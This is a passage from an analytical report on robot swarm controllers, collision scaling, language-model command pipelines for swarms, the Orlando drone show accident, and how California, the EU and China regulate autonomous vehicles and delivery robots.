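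Díez and Aznar (2026) use a different remedy in *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design*. Their four simulated robots explore a corridor, each with one camera and no communication. They first trained a small network to steer a single robot around fixed obstacles. They then created 32 variants of that network, ran each variant on all four robots at once, and used the scores to produce the next 32, for up to 2,000 rounds. The variant stayed fixed throughout each trial, so no robot's behaviour shifted partway through. However, each variant practised only with copies of itself in a group of four, so the results are weak evidence of how it would behave in a larger group or on a sidewalk with another company's robots.

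The reward was 5 points for driving forward, 0.5 for turning, −1 for stopping and −10 for a collision. Díez and Aznar chose these values after trying others. With a smaller collision penalty the robots drove recklessly, with a smaller penalty for stopping they tended to stand still, and with a larger reward for turning they spun on the spot.

Jin and colleagues restrict the network to setting how strongly the robot responds to forces that the developers have defined, such as attraction to a target or repulsion from a wall, and how readily it switches roles. The network doesn't choose the robot's velocity directly. One of these forces moves a robot out of a crowd at a speed of D·|∇ρ|/ρ, where ρ is the local density of robots, ∇ρ is how steeply that density changes and D is a number the network sets within fixed bounds. If density rises by 50% per metre and D is 0.1 m²/s, the robot moves away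 from the crowd at 0.05 m/s. An engineer can read these settings, which is an advantage over a network that outputs only wheel speeds. The team tested the method in simulation and on e-pucks, small wheeled robots for laboratory use.

### From a bamboo forest to a crowded corridor

*Swarm of Micro Flying Robots in the Wild* (2022), by Xin Zhou and colleagues at Zhejiang University, describes the best-known outdoor flight by a swarm, in which ten palm-sized drones flew through a bamboo forest. Each drone located itself with its own cameras and motion sensors, and radio measurements of the distances between drones helped to correct its drift. It planned its path by solving an optimisation problem, not with a learned policy. The path had to be smooth and avoid both the stems and the other drones' announced paths, and the drone replanned as new stems came into view.

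*Learning Vision-Based Agile Flight via Differentiable Physics* (2025) replaces the planner with a trained network. Training simulates the drone with a simple physics model, calculates how each command affected the flight and adjusts the network accordingly. The drones coordinate without exchanging messages, and the network runs on a $21 computer. A single drone succeeded in 90% of its flights through unfamiliar, cluttered surroundings, which is impressive for such cheap hardware. But if ten drones each had an independent 90% chance of success, all ten would succeed only about 35% of the time.

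Some swarms still use planning. In *Distributed Stochastic Optimal Control for Pattern-Oriented Swarms*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) used an optimising controller to fly 15 drones in formation indoors and four outdoors. When a drone drops out, the others spread to fill the gap without anyone assigning them new places.

These experiments are hard to compare because they measure different things:

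| Experiment | Controller | Robots | How a robot locates itself | Collisions or success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboo forest, 2022 | Planning | 10 real drones | Onboard cameras and motion sensors, with radio distances to the others | Demonstration flights |
| Group flight by vision, 2025 | Learned | Several real drones | Can fly without estimating its position | 90% success for one drone alone |
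| Corridor exploration, 2026 | Learned | 2 to 16, simulated | Doesn't; it reacts to its camera image | Some robots touching for 0.45% of the time with 2 robots, 34.57% with 16 |
| Flocking towards a light, 2026 | Planning | 10 to 137, simulated | The simulator supplies its position | 1 contact in 15 minutes with 25 robots, 86,000 with 137 |

The bottom two rows are the most informative, because both teams varied the number of robots and counted the collisions.

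The 34.57% in the corridor is easy to misread. It is the average share of the time during which at least one robot was touching another, which grows with the number of pairs even if each pair behaves as before. Suppose each pair touches for a share p of the time, independently of the rest. With n robots there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the share of time with some contact is

1 − (1 − p)^(n(n−1)/2).

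In the same corridor, four robots had contact 2.06% of the time, which gives p ≈ 0.35%. Sixteen robots form 120 pairs, compared with six for four robots, and the formula predicts contact 34% of the time. The extra pairs can therefore account for nearly all of the increase. Each robot would be in contact with another about 5% of the time, compared with 1% in the group of four. That is still far too often for robots among people, but it doesn't mean the controller broke down in the crowd.

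The training method also made a large difference. With 16 robots, a second policy that Díez and Aznar trained using a different search method had contact only 15.95% of the time, compared with 20.25% for a hand-written rule using lidar.

In flocking experiments, contacts between robots rose much faster than the number of possible pairs. Shrestha and colleagues had robots follow a moving light in a square arena 0.8 m wide. Over 15 minutes, a group of 25 robots averaged one contact in total, a group of 50 had about 420 and a group of 100 had about 37,000. Going from 50 to 100 robots roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs, but contacts rose 87-fold. Each robot went from about one contact a minute to one every 1.2 seconds.

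The robots' target spacing was 7 cm between centres, which allowed at most 137 robots in the arena. Although 100 robots covered only 22% of the floor, they were crowded together because they were all heading for the same bright spot. They also could not stop, because the controller had a minimum speed of 1 cm/s. The contacts were brief and shallow, since a separate program pushed touching robots apart. Such contacts hardly matter for a 6 cm robot, but a swarm of delivery robots with the same contact pattern would be unusable long before the sidewalk was full.

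### Why good robots can make a bad group

A group of robots can fail at a task even when each robot does what it was designed to do. *Fluidic Body* (Eguchi, Yoshida and colleagues, 2026) shows this with 16 simulated robots, each 3 cm wide. In one of the controllers it tests, each robot heads for the goal while avoiding its neighbours and any obstacles. This controller is closely related to the avoidance rule that Jack in Munich uses to predict pedestrians. All 16 robots had to get past some obstacles and into a small frame within a minute, and with this controller they succeeded in only 8 of 50 trials.

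Under the avoidance rule, obstacles deflected a few robots, which got stuck behind them. The rule had no term to draw strays back to the others, so the group moved on without them. A controller that used forces between neighbours to make the swarm move like a runny liquid succeeded in 49 of 50 trials. But the liquid swarm pushed an object to a goal in only 18 of 50 trials, because the robots spread around the object and pushed in different directions. The swarm using the avoidance rule succeeded at that task in all 50. Neither controller was better at both tasks, so a score on one task is weak evidence of how well a controller will do on another.

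The task also affects collisions. Shrestha and colleagues ran 100 robots with the same controller and the same safety limits in three tasks. The robots had about 37,000 contacts when they followed a light, 2,700 when they wandered with no light, and 350 when they circled it. Robots on a circular path mostly travel the same way as their neighbours, whereas robots converging on one point meet head-on. With only ten robots, however, wandering caused 25 contacts and the other two tasks caused none, because robots without a common goal approached each other from all directions.

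A shared policy can also make robots behave too similarly. Two identical robots that meet head-on in a corridor may keep swerving to the same side of it and block each other indefinitely. Díez and Aznar found that such jams cleared by themselves in their simulation, because no two robots sensed the scene from exactly the same angle and their reactions soon diverged. However, a product should not rely on these small differences in viewpoint. The shared policy also brings back the risk of a common-cause failure, which removing the central server was supposed to reduce.

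The reward that training maximises can be high even when robots collide often. In the crowded corridor, the policy with the 34.57% contact rate earned an average of 176 points per robot in a group of four and 301 in a group of 16. A robot loses 10 points for a collision and can earn them back with two steps forward. Díez and Aznar suggest that 16 robots may be the best number for this corridor, because larger groups explored more of it. That is reasonable if the robots are cheap and alone in the building, but the collision rate would rule it out in a public corridor.

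Díez and Aznar's results also depend on what happens after a collision. In most tests, a robot could back off and carry on. When they made robots stop permanently after a collision, the policy that explored better of the two covered 44% less of the original corridor, because the stopped robots blocked the others. This version of the test is more relevant to public places, since a robot that has just hit a person should stay where it is, as the Cruise crash showed.

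### What a test or a proof can establish

A test with a few robots is a poor guide to how a large swarm will behave. With 25 robots, Shrestha and colleagues' swarm had one contact in 15 minutes and would have passed almost any reasonable safety test, but with 100 robots it had 37,000 contacts. Developers therefore need to test at several densities, up to and beyond the highest they intend to allow. The swarm's operating domain should then include a maximum number of robots per square metre, just as a car's includes a maximum speed. In public spaces, people and prams would have to count towards that limit, because they take up space too.

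Learned policies need this more than most. Jin and colleagues warn that a policy that performs well in training may not stay stable when the density of the swarm or the layout of its surroundings changes. Zhang and colleagues similarly object that learned swarm controllers lack formal safety guarantees and can behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations. They have some reason to stress this because they are presenting a rival method, but the corridor results suggest the concern is fair. They also mention a learned flocking method with a success rate approaching 99%. At a 1% failure rate, a swarm that made 20 trips a day would fail about once every five days.

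Formal verification replaces some testing with mathematics. One approach is to check every situation a system could reach. This works for a traffic light but quickly becomes impossible for a swarm. If each robot can be in 100 places and face four ways, it has 400 possible states, and ten robots together have 400¹⁰, or about 10²⁶. A computer that checked a billion combinations a second would need more than three billion years. Engineers therefore prove properties of a simplified model, and the proof applies to the real robots only to the extent that the model matches them.

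*It Is Much Safer to Be Sparse than Connected* (2026) gives such a proof for keeping a swarm out of a danger zone. It doesn't assume that anyone knows exactly where the robots are. Each robot has a cloud of probability around its measured position, and ρ is the sum of these clouds at each point. The safety condition limits the total of ρ² inside the zone A:

∫_A ρ² dr ≤ ε,

where ε is a small allowance for uncertainty. The controller may choose only movements that keep this condition true. The proof covers errors in both positioning and movement, as long as they follow the assumed pattern of noise.

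Squaring ρ helps to explain the paper's title. Two robots at the edge of the zone contribute twice as much to the total as one if their clouds don't overlap, but four times as much if their clouds coincide, because ρ doubles and ρ² quadruples. A tightly packed group therefore uses up the allowance sooner than a sparse one. In the paper's simulations and an experiment with six real robots, sparse groups met the limit more easily. However, a central controller calculates the movements from the positions of all the robots, so the method's guarantee for the whole group doesn't automatically apply to a swarm in which each robot has information only about its surroundings.

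A safety limit also has to leave the robot at least one permitted move. When Shrestha and colleagues imposed their limits strictly, 8–10% of the robots' calculations had no solution, even with just 25 robots, and the robots fell back on a simpler rule. As an alternative, the team let a robot break the limit at a penalty when it had no other choice. That version nearly always found a solution, but the solution could still steer robots into each other. With 100 robots, one form of it had about 117,000 contacts, compared with 91,000 for its strict counterpart.

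The version with the fewest contacts measured the gap from a point slightly ahead of the robot. Turning immediately moves that point sideways, so the filter can make the robot steer around a neighbour as well as brake. If the gap is measured from the robot's centre, turning doesn't immediately change it, so the filter can only make the robot brake. Measuring from the forward point cut contacts by a factor of 2.5 in small and medium-sized groups but only 1.2 near the packing limit, where the robots had little free space to steer into.

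Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the swarm maintains both safety and order. The claim about order is well supported, since neighbouring robots kept moving in similar directions even at the packing limit. The claim about safety is hard to reconcile with 86,000 contacts in 15 minutes. A crowded swarm can look orderly on video while its members bump into each other more than once a second.

### Commands in plain language

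People can't steer dozens of robots individually, so some developers want to let users describe a task in words. In *CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026), a spoken or typed order such as "find the target, then stop" passes through several programs before a robot moves. The first translates it into English. A trained safety classifier then rejects orders that seem dangerous or unrelated to the robots' work. A language model turns each remaining order into a behaviour tree, a branching plan made of conditions ("target detected?") and actions ("approach"). Finally, a parser checks the plan's format and compares every step with a list of permitted ones, and it blocks the whole plan if any part is malformed or not on the list.

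The team trained the language model further on 2,063 artificial examples and tested it on 50 new ones. Before this training, none of its plans passed the parser when the prompt contained no examples. After the training, 72% passed without examples in the prompt and 98% passed with two worked examples. Majeed and Majid conclude that a language model should only propose plans and that fixed checks must decide what the robots may execute. This division is sensible, since a rejected plan wastes only a few seconds.

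The parser can accept a plan that is wrong. One of the test orders tells the swarm to check whether the path is clear and then form a line. If a plan left out the check, the parser could still accept it because the remaining steps would all be permitted. The team scored plans partly by how closely their text matched a reference plan, which doesn't show whether the robots would do what the person meant. The safety classifier should catch dangerous orders earlier, but Majeed and Majid didn't test it separately, so how many it would miss is unknown. It also assesses only the order, although the safety of an order such as "form a line at the centre" depends on how busy the hall is.

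Speed is also a limit, as it is for humanoids that a language model directs. Translating a spoken order took about four seconds, and the language model started only after that, so each robot still needs its own fast controller to avoid people in its way.

The whole system ran in a simulator. Majeed and Majid restrict its use to research, education and controlled simulations or laboratories. For anything beyond that, they want human approval of sensitive tasks, a fixed boundary, an emergency stop, monitoring while the robots run and a risk assessment for the specific site. An emergency stop has to reach every robot, which means adding a central signal to a system designed to work without one, but the added safety seems worth it.

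### Swarms that aren't, and a drone show in Orlando

Hardly any robots that the public meets belong to swarms in the strict sense. Chicago's delivery robots, the taxis in San Francisco and Wuhan, and the cars in Nashville all relied on central services, even when headlines called them swarms. The experiments with local control took place in simulators, laboratories and a forest, and the outdoor flights by Zhang and colleagues used four drones.

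At the computer graphics conference SIGGRAPH in 2025, Eguchi and colleagues let visitors use their hand to steer what looked like a swarm of small wheeled robots around everyday objects on a table. An open hand made the group flow around obstacles, and a closed hand made it pack together and push things. Over four days, 88 people filled in a questionnaire. On average, they rated the feeling that their hand directly controlled the robots at 3.8 out of 5, and some compared it to leading a colony of ants.

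A central laptop coordinated the robots, however. Each robot worked out its position from patterns projected onto the table and reported it to the laptop, which simulated the liquid and sent every robot a target position ten times a second. The most common complaint was the robots' delay in responding to hand movements, which came partly from the radio link and partly from the robots having to turn before they could drive. This delay is a minor problem in a 3 cm robot on a table, but it would be a safety problem in a larger machine.

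Drone light shows are even further from a swarm, because designers calculate every path in advance so that no two drones come too close. During the show, each drone uses satellite positioning to follow its own script and usually doesn't sense the drones around it. The show is safe as long as every drone has the right script and starts from the right place.

At a holiday drone show in Orlando, Florida, on December 21, 2024, several of the 500 drones collided and fell, and one hit a seven-year-old boy, who needed heart surgery. The NTSB's preliminary report describes two errors before the launch. The drones' layout was 7 degrees out of line with the planned flight paths, and the launch settings had not reached the drones properly. Together these errors led to the collisions and reduced the safety distance between the show and the audience.

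If every drone has the same 7-degree error, the whole picture rotates and the drones keep their distance from each other. But a drone 100 m from the centre of rotation ends up about 12 m from its intended position, and may be much closer to the crowd. If only some drones have the corrected settings, paths that the designers had kept apart can cross, and a drone that can't detect its neighbours has no way to avoid them.

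With the local sensing of a real swarm, the drones might have avoided each other that evening. They might still have flown towards the audience, because a drone can dodge another by moving towards the crowd. To keep the audience safe, each drone needs a boundary that it will not cross, regardless of its script or its neighbours' movements. That boundary must be set separately from the show's launch settings, because otherwise one bad file could move both the flight paths and the boundary.

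## Rules for robots in public: California, the European Union and China

California, the European Union and China regulate self-driving machines in different ways. California gives permits to companies, the EU sets safety requirements for products, and China approves types of vehicle. Several of the main rules are new or have yet to take effect:

| Rule | Main subject | Status in early December 2026 |
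|---|---|---|
| California's autonomous-vehicle regulations | Companies that run self-driving road vehicles | Adopted on April 28, 2026, with some parts phased in later |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines, including most sidewalk robots | Applies from January 20, 2027 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Compensation for defective products, including software | Covers products that enter the market or service after December 9, 2026 |
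| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk AI in products | AI that affects the safety of regulated products | Apply from August 2, 2028 |
| China's standard GB 44721-2026 | Self-driving cars, buses and trucks | Takes effect on July 1, 2027 |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's date from August 2027 to August 2028 but did not change the Machinery Regulation's start date.

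### California: permits for companies

A company that wants to run driverless cars commercially in California must first test them with a safety driver and then without one. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives the minimum as 50,000 miles at each stage, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles. The company also submits a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that its system poses no unreasonable risk of injury.

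California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists the changes that need new approval after a company has permission to deploy. They include a new area or type of road, different hours, another vehicle model and a top speed more than 15 mph higher. Software updates are not on the list. One Waymo release changed how the software predicted traffic and made cars drive past stopped school buses. Such a change alone would not need approval, though the company must still certify that it will update its software when safety requires it.

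Companies with testing permits must send the DMV the crash reports that they send to NHTSA. Those that test without a driver must also report "vehicle immobilizations" every month. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires them to state whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on rail tracks, and whether other cars from the same company were stuck within 50 metres. The information about nearby cars should help the state notice a common-cause failure.

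However, a stop counts as an immobilization only if somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. At most about 60 of Waymo's 1,593 long stops in the San Francisco blackout would have counted. Yet a car that eventually drives on by itself can hold up an ambulance for just as long. A rule based on how long a car blocks the road would be more useful.

Police normally give a traffic ticket to the driver. Since July 1, 2026, an officer who sees an apparent violation by a self-driving car can instead issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company. The company has 72 hours to respond, according to Inside Global Tech, a legal blog. The notice is probably less important as a punishment than as a record the DMV can use when it reviews a permit.

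The DMV can reduce a company's fleet, operating area or hours, or require a person on board. It can act immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish. No one needs to have been hurt, which is why the department could bar Waymo from freeways. A company can request a hearing, but the restriction stays in place in the meantime. The DMV may also suspend vehicles under an open federal recall, so it seems to have had grounds to stop Waymo's whole fleet in November, but it chose the narrower freeway ban.

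### The EU: requirements for products

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies to a delivery robot wherever it drives, because it is a powered machine. The maker must assess the risks, meet a list of health and safety requirements and keep a technical file. For most machines, the maker can do this without outside approval, but an independent body has to assess safety functions that use machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". It is debatable whether this phrase covers a network that stops learning before the robot leaves the factory, as most do. If it doesn't, the maker of a robot with a trained pedestrian detector may not need an independent assessment.

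The Machinery Regulation also requires self-driving machines to have a supervisory function that lets a person receive warnings and stop the machine remotely. The machine must not operate when this function is inactive. This rule is sensible on a farm or in a warehouse, but on a sidewalk it can leave a robot that loses its connection stopped on a kerb ramp.

The AI Act originally added its own requirements for high-risk AI in machinery. Under the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission will instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, describes this change as a late amendment that was long contentious. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the change removes the AI Act's separate technical obligations for manufacturers.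 This should spare them duplicate paperwork if the Commission finishes on time.

Whether a robot's software falls under these requirements depends partly on whether it counts as a "safety component". The new definition covers any component that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. According to the Omnibus's introductory text, software meant only for automation, convenience or efficiency has no safety function.

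Suppose a delivery robot has one network that stops it for pedestrians and another that chooses its path. The stopping network is clearly a safety component. The path planner can also endanger people if it fails, because it can steer the robot into somebody. By the definition's wording, it should count too, even if the maker describes it as mere automation. If regulators relied on the maker's description, companies would have a reason to avoid calling their software a safety function.

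The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that robot makers must assess risks against current technical standards even before the EU publishes the standards meant for the new rules.

### China: a standard for the vehicle

GB 44721-2026 is China's first mandatory standard for vehicles that drive themselves, either with a person ready to take over (Level 3) or without one (Level 4). USITO's *SAMR & SAC Released Mandatory National Standard Intelligent and Connected Vehicle* reports that it covers passenger and goods vehicles, from cars to heavy trucks. According to Internet Info Agency, new models that fail the standard will not get type approval, so companies cannot sell them.

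According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide to the country's rules, a manufacturer must show that it has a safety management system covering the vehicle's whole life and a file of safety evidence. It must also show that the vehicle is at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver, which is a stricter benchmark than the average human driver. Inspectors review the company's processes and documents, then confirm the results with tests on a track, on roads and in simulation.

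The standard gained importance after the Wuhan stoppage. ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) reports, without naming a source, that Baidu had programmed its cars to stop wherever they were if they lost their cloud connection. It also reports that the standard's approval draft, finished on June 16, requires a car to respond reasonably using its own onboard system when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails, and forbids leaving the problem to remote staff.

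California requires a backup communications network and asks the company to describe what the car can do if the link fails. China's draft goes further by requiring the car to handle the failure, but the effect of this rule depends largely on what counts as "reasonable". If ifeng's account is right, the cars in Wuhan did respond on their own, by stopping in the middle of ring roads. The inspectors' tests should therefore include disconnecting a group of moving cars and checking that they leave the traffic lanes.

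Some Chinese cities also require many more remote staff than American companies use. Shanghai's rules for test and demonstration vehicles, which took effect on October 30, 2026, require one remote safety officer per vehicle by default, but with approval one officer can supervise up to three. At that ratio, Waymo's 3,000 cars would have needed 1,000 people on duty in February 2026, when it had about 70. The jobs differ, since Waymo's staff answer questions and don't supervise each car. Still, a company with one person for every three cars would probably have coped better with San Francisco's blackout, though paying that many people might make the taxis unprofitable.

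Under a draft revision of China's Road Traffic Safety Law, if a car breaks a traffic rule while driving itself, the manufacturer or importer would have to deal with the violation unless it proved that the automated driving function was unrelated to it. The draft would also let authorities order a company to suspend a risky system. The legislature published the draft for comment in August 2026 and has not enacted it.

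### A delivery robot after an overnight update

Suppose a company builds and runs delivery robots that weigh 45 kg and travel at up to 5 mph on sidewalks. One night it installs an update that makes the robots wait less for pedestrians. The next morning, one of the robots knocks a woman down, and she breaks her wrist. The EU answers below assume that the robot entered service after January 20, 2027.

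| Question | California | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have tested it? | The company, if its city permit requires testing | The maker, in some cases with an independent body | The company, where local rules require testing |
| Who must report the injury? | The company, if its permit requires reports | The maker, if it has reason to believe the robots pose a risk | The company, where local rules require reports |
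| Who can stop the fleet? | The city | A national product-safety authority | Usually the local authorities |
| Who might pay? | The maker or operator | The maker, or the operator under national law | The producer, seller or operator |
| What must she prove? | Negligence, or that a defect caused the injury | A defect that caused the injury, with help from legal presumptions | This may depend on whether the robot counts as a motor vehicle |

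In California, a company would need a DMV permit, a safety case and tens of thousands of test miles if its robot were a car. But the state wrote these rules for road vehicles. Even the "low-speed" class covers only vehicles with a top speed between 20 and 25 mph, and applicants must certify that their vehicles meet federal motor-vehicle standards. Regulating sidewalk robots has therefore mostly fallen to cities. A city can require injury reports, as Chicago's pilot does, but a company's duties can differ from one city to the next.

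China's national standard and its mandatory standard for software updates don't cover the robot either, because they apply only to cars, buses and trucks. The draft traffic law leaves delivery robots and similar machines to separate measures that ministries have yet to write. Some places have local rules. Yantai, a coastal city, has set test thresholds, speed limits and requirements for preserving crash data. *智能网联汽车封闭试验场地测试技术规范 第2部分*, a draft from Beijing's market regulator, describes closed-course tests for delivery vehicles.

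The EU's rules cover the robot best, because the Machinery Regulation applies to machinery rather than cars. But the overnight update may not need a new assessment by an independent body, because the regulation's stricter procedure for a "substantial modification" applies to changes that the maker did not foresee or plan, and the company planned this one. The maker must still ensure that the updated robot meets the safety requirements, but an authority might not check this until after the woman's fall.

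The EU's compulsory motor insurance still leaves out slow robots. As amended by Directive (EU) 2021/2118, the requirement applies to vehicles that can exceed 25 km/h, and to those above 25 kg that can exceed 14 km/h. The robot in the example weighs enough but reaches only 8 km/h, so it needs insurance only if a member state requires it. Coco 2, the Chicago company's newer robot, can reach 21 km/h and would need insurance under the EU rule if it weighs as much as its predecessor. A slow robot is less dangerous but can still break someone's wrist, and a small start-up without insurance may be unable to pay for the injury.

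### Proving that the software was at fault

The new Product Liability Directive could make the woman's case much easier in the EU. She would still have to prove her injury, a defect and the link between them. But if she presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose evidence such as the robot's logs. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. The court can also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction, or when a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

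Under the 1985 directive, which the new one replaces, a maker can escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product into circulation. A company could argue that a robot was safe when it left the factory and became dangerous a year later. The new directive removes this defence for defects caused by software updates under the maker's control. But robots already in service by December 9, 2026 generally stay under the old rules, even if they later receive the same update, so people injured by identical robots could have different rights.

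California has no equivalent law specifically for robots, but its courts have long allowed injured bystanders to sue a manufacturer without proving carelessness. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a victim shows that a product's design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. This would help the woman because she wouldn't need to find the faulty line of code or explain a neural network. The company might reply that it built the fleet for its own use and never put the robot on the market. She could then sue for negligence and ask why the company shortened the waiting time and how it tested the change. The company's reply would be weaker under the EU's directive, which also covers products that a company puts into service itself.

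In September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court issued a guidance opinion confirming that victims of self-driving car crashes can claim against the producer or seller of a defective vehicle. Courts can order companies to hand over complete driving data when it is needed to establish the cause. Existing traffic law also favours pedestrians over motor vehicles. If the pedestrian did nothing wrong, the motor vehicle's side pays, starting with its insurer. If a court decides that a delivery robot is not a motor vehicle, the woman may instead have to prove negligence or a product defect, which could make her claim harder than if a car had hit her.

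### Technical standards for sidewalks

International standards could fill some of these gaps, though companies need not follow them unless a law, permit or contract requires it. ISO 13482 covers the safety of the robot itself. Its 2014 edition applies to personal care robots, such as mobile helpers and machines that carry people, and the revision extends to service robots in general. Under the standard, the manufacturer identifies hazards such as a collision or a loss of stability and designs the robot to reduce them. ISO 25785-1, a draft standard for balancing robots, is for industrial settings and so would not apply on sidewalks.

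A robot can meet a product standard such as ISO 13482 and still make the sidewalk unusable for someone in a wheelchair. ISO 4448, a series of standards still largely in draft, covers how mobile robots should share sidewalks, crossings and kerbs with people and with each other. Cities need to address both the product and its use of public space, so a permit could require a robot to meet ISO 13482 and also limit how many robots may wait outside one restaurant.

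In April 2026, the standards body ASTM International, the US standards agency NIST, the Urban Robotics Foundation and the Boston robotics organisation MassRobotics published a report on robots in public spaces. The Robot Report's *Setting the rules for robots in public spaces* (2026) lists its concerns as rules that vary by city, unclear responsibilities and unsettled expectations of how robots should behave. The report suggests that governance, more than technology, may be the biggest barrier to growth. That fits the complaints about blocked ramps in Chicago, since a robot can work as intended and still block a ramp. It fits the broken bus shelters less well, since permits would not have helped the robots detect the glass.

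### Approval first, or monitoring and recall?

The main argument for approval before deployment is that pedestrians shouldn't be the ones who discover a fault. A track test with a dummy could have shown that Cruise's car would drive on after running someone over. China will apply this principle to cars from July 2027. Manufacturers will have to set up complete safety systems before they deploy Level 3 or Level 4 vehicles, according to *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (Cheng, 2026).

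Approval tests find common and foreseeable faults much better than rare ones. According to Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so they would average 0.19 over California's 50,000 test miles. A car five times as dangerous would average 0.94, and it would still have a 39% chance of completing the test without an injury crash. The test therefore can't show that a car is as safe as a human driver, but it does reveal faults that occur every few thousand miles in ordinary traffic.

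Approval also takes time. The EU postponed its AI rules for products largely because the standards and authorities that companies needed weren't ready. Delay leads to more injuries if the new machine is safer than what it replaces. By Waymo's figures, its cars have 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. At that rate, delaying a fleet that drives 2 million miles a week by six months would mean about 160 more injury crashes. Regulators can only make this calculation in hindsight, because they don't know whether a new company's cars will be as safe as Waymo's. A delivery robot may also replace a bicycle courier who rarely hurts anyone.

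Requiring approval for every update would be harder to justify. California's DMV has 30 business days to decide whether an application is complete, and another 30 to request corrections. If each safety fix went through that process, a fault that injured one person a month could injure about three more people before the company learned what to correct in its application. The regulator could stop the fleet in the meantime, but then companies would have a reason to avoid reporting small faults.

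Allowing a system into use, then monitoring it and recalling it if necessary, avoids these delays and uses evidence from real streets. California largely treats software updates this way. But this approach relies on companies to report honestly and on repairs to work. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports, and Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after their recall. Companies also have nothing to report until someone has been hurt or endangered.

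The number of people at risk depends on the size of the fleet. Suppose the update in the example makes each robot knock somebody down once every 1,000 days of operation on average, and the company needs three days to trace the fault and stop the robots. With 100 robots, the first accident happens after about ten days on average, followed by an average of 0.3 more before the company stops the robots. With 10,000 robots, there are about ten accidents a day, so about 30 people are knocked down in those three days.

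For this reason, larger fleets should have stricter safeguards. A city can reasonably let a company try 20 slow robots after a basic safety check and rely mostly on monitoring. A company with thousands of robots should have to test every update in a fixed set of dangerous situations, in simulation and on a closed course. For an urgent fix, these tests need not take more than a day or two. The company should then release the update in stages. If 100 of the 10,000 robots had received the faulty update first, they would probably have knocked down one or two people instead of 30.
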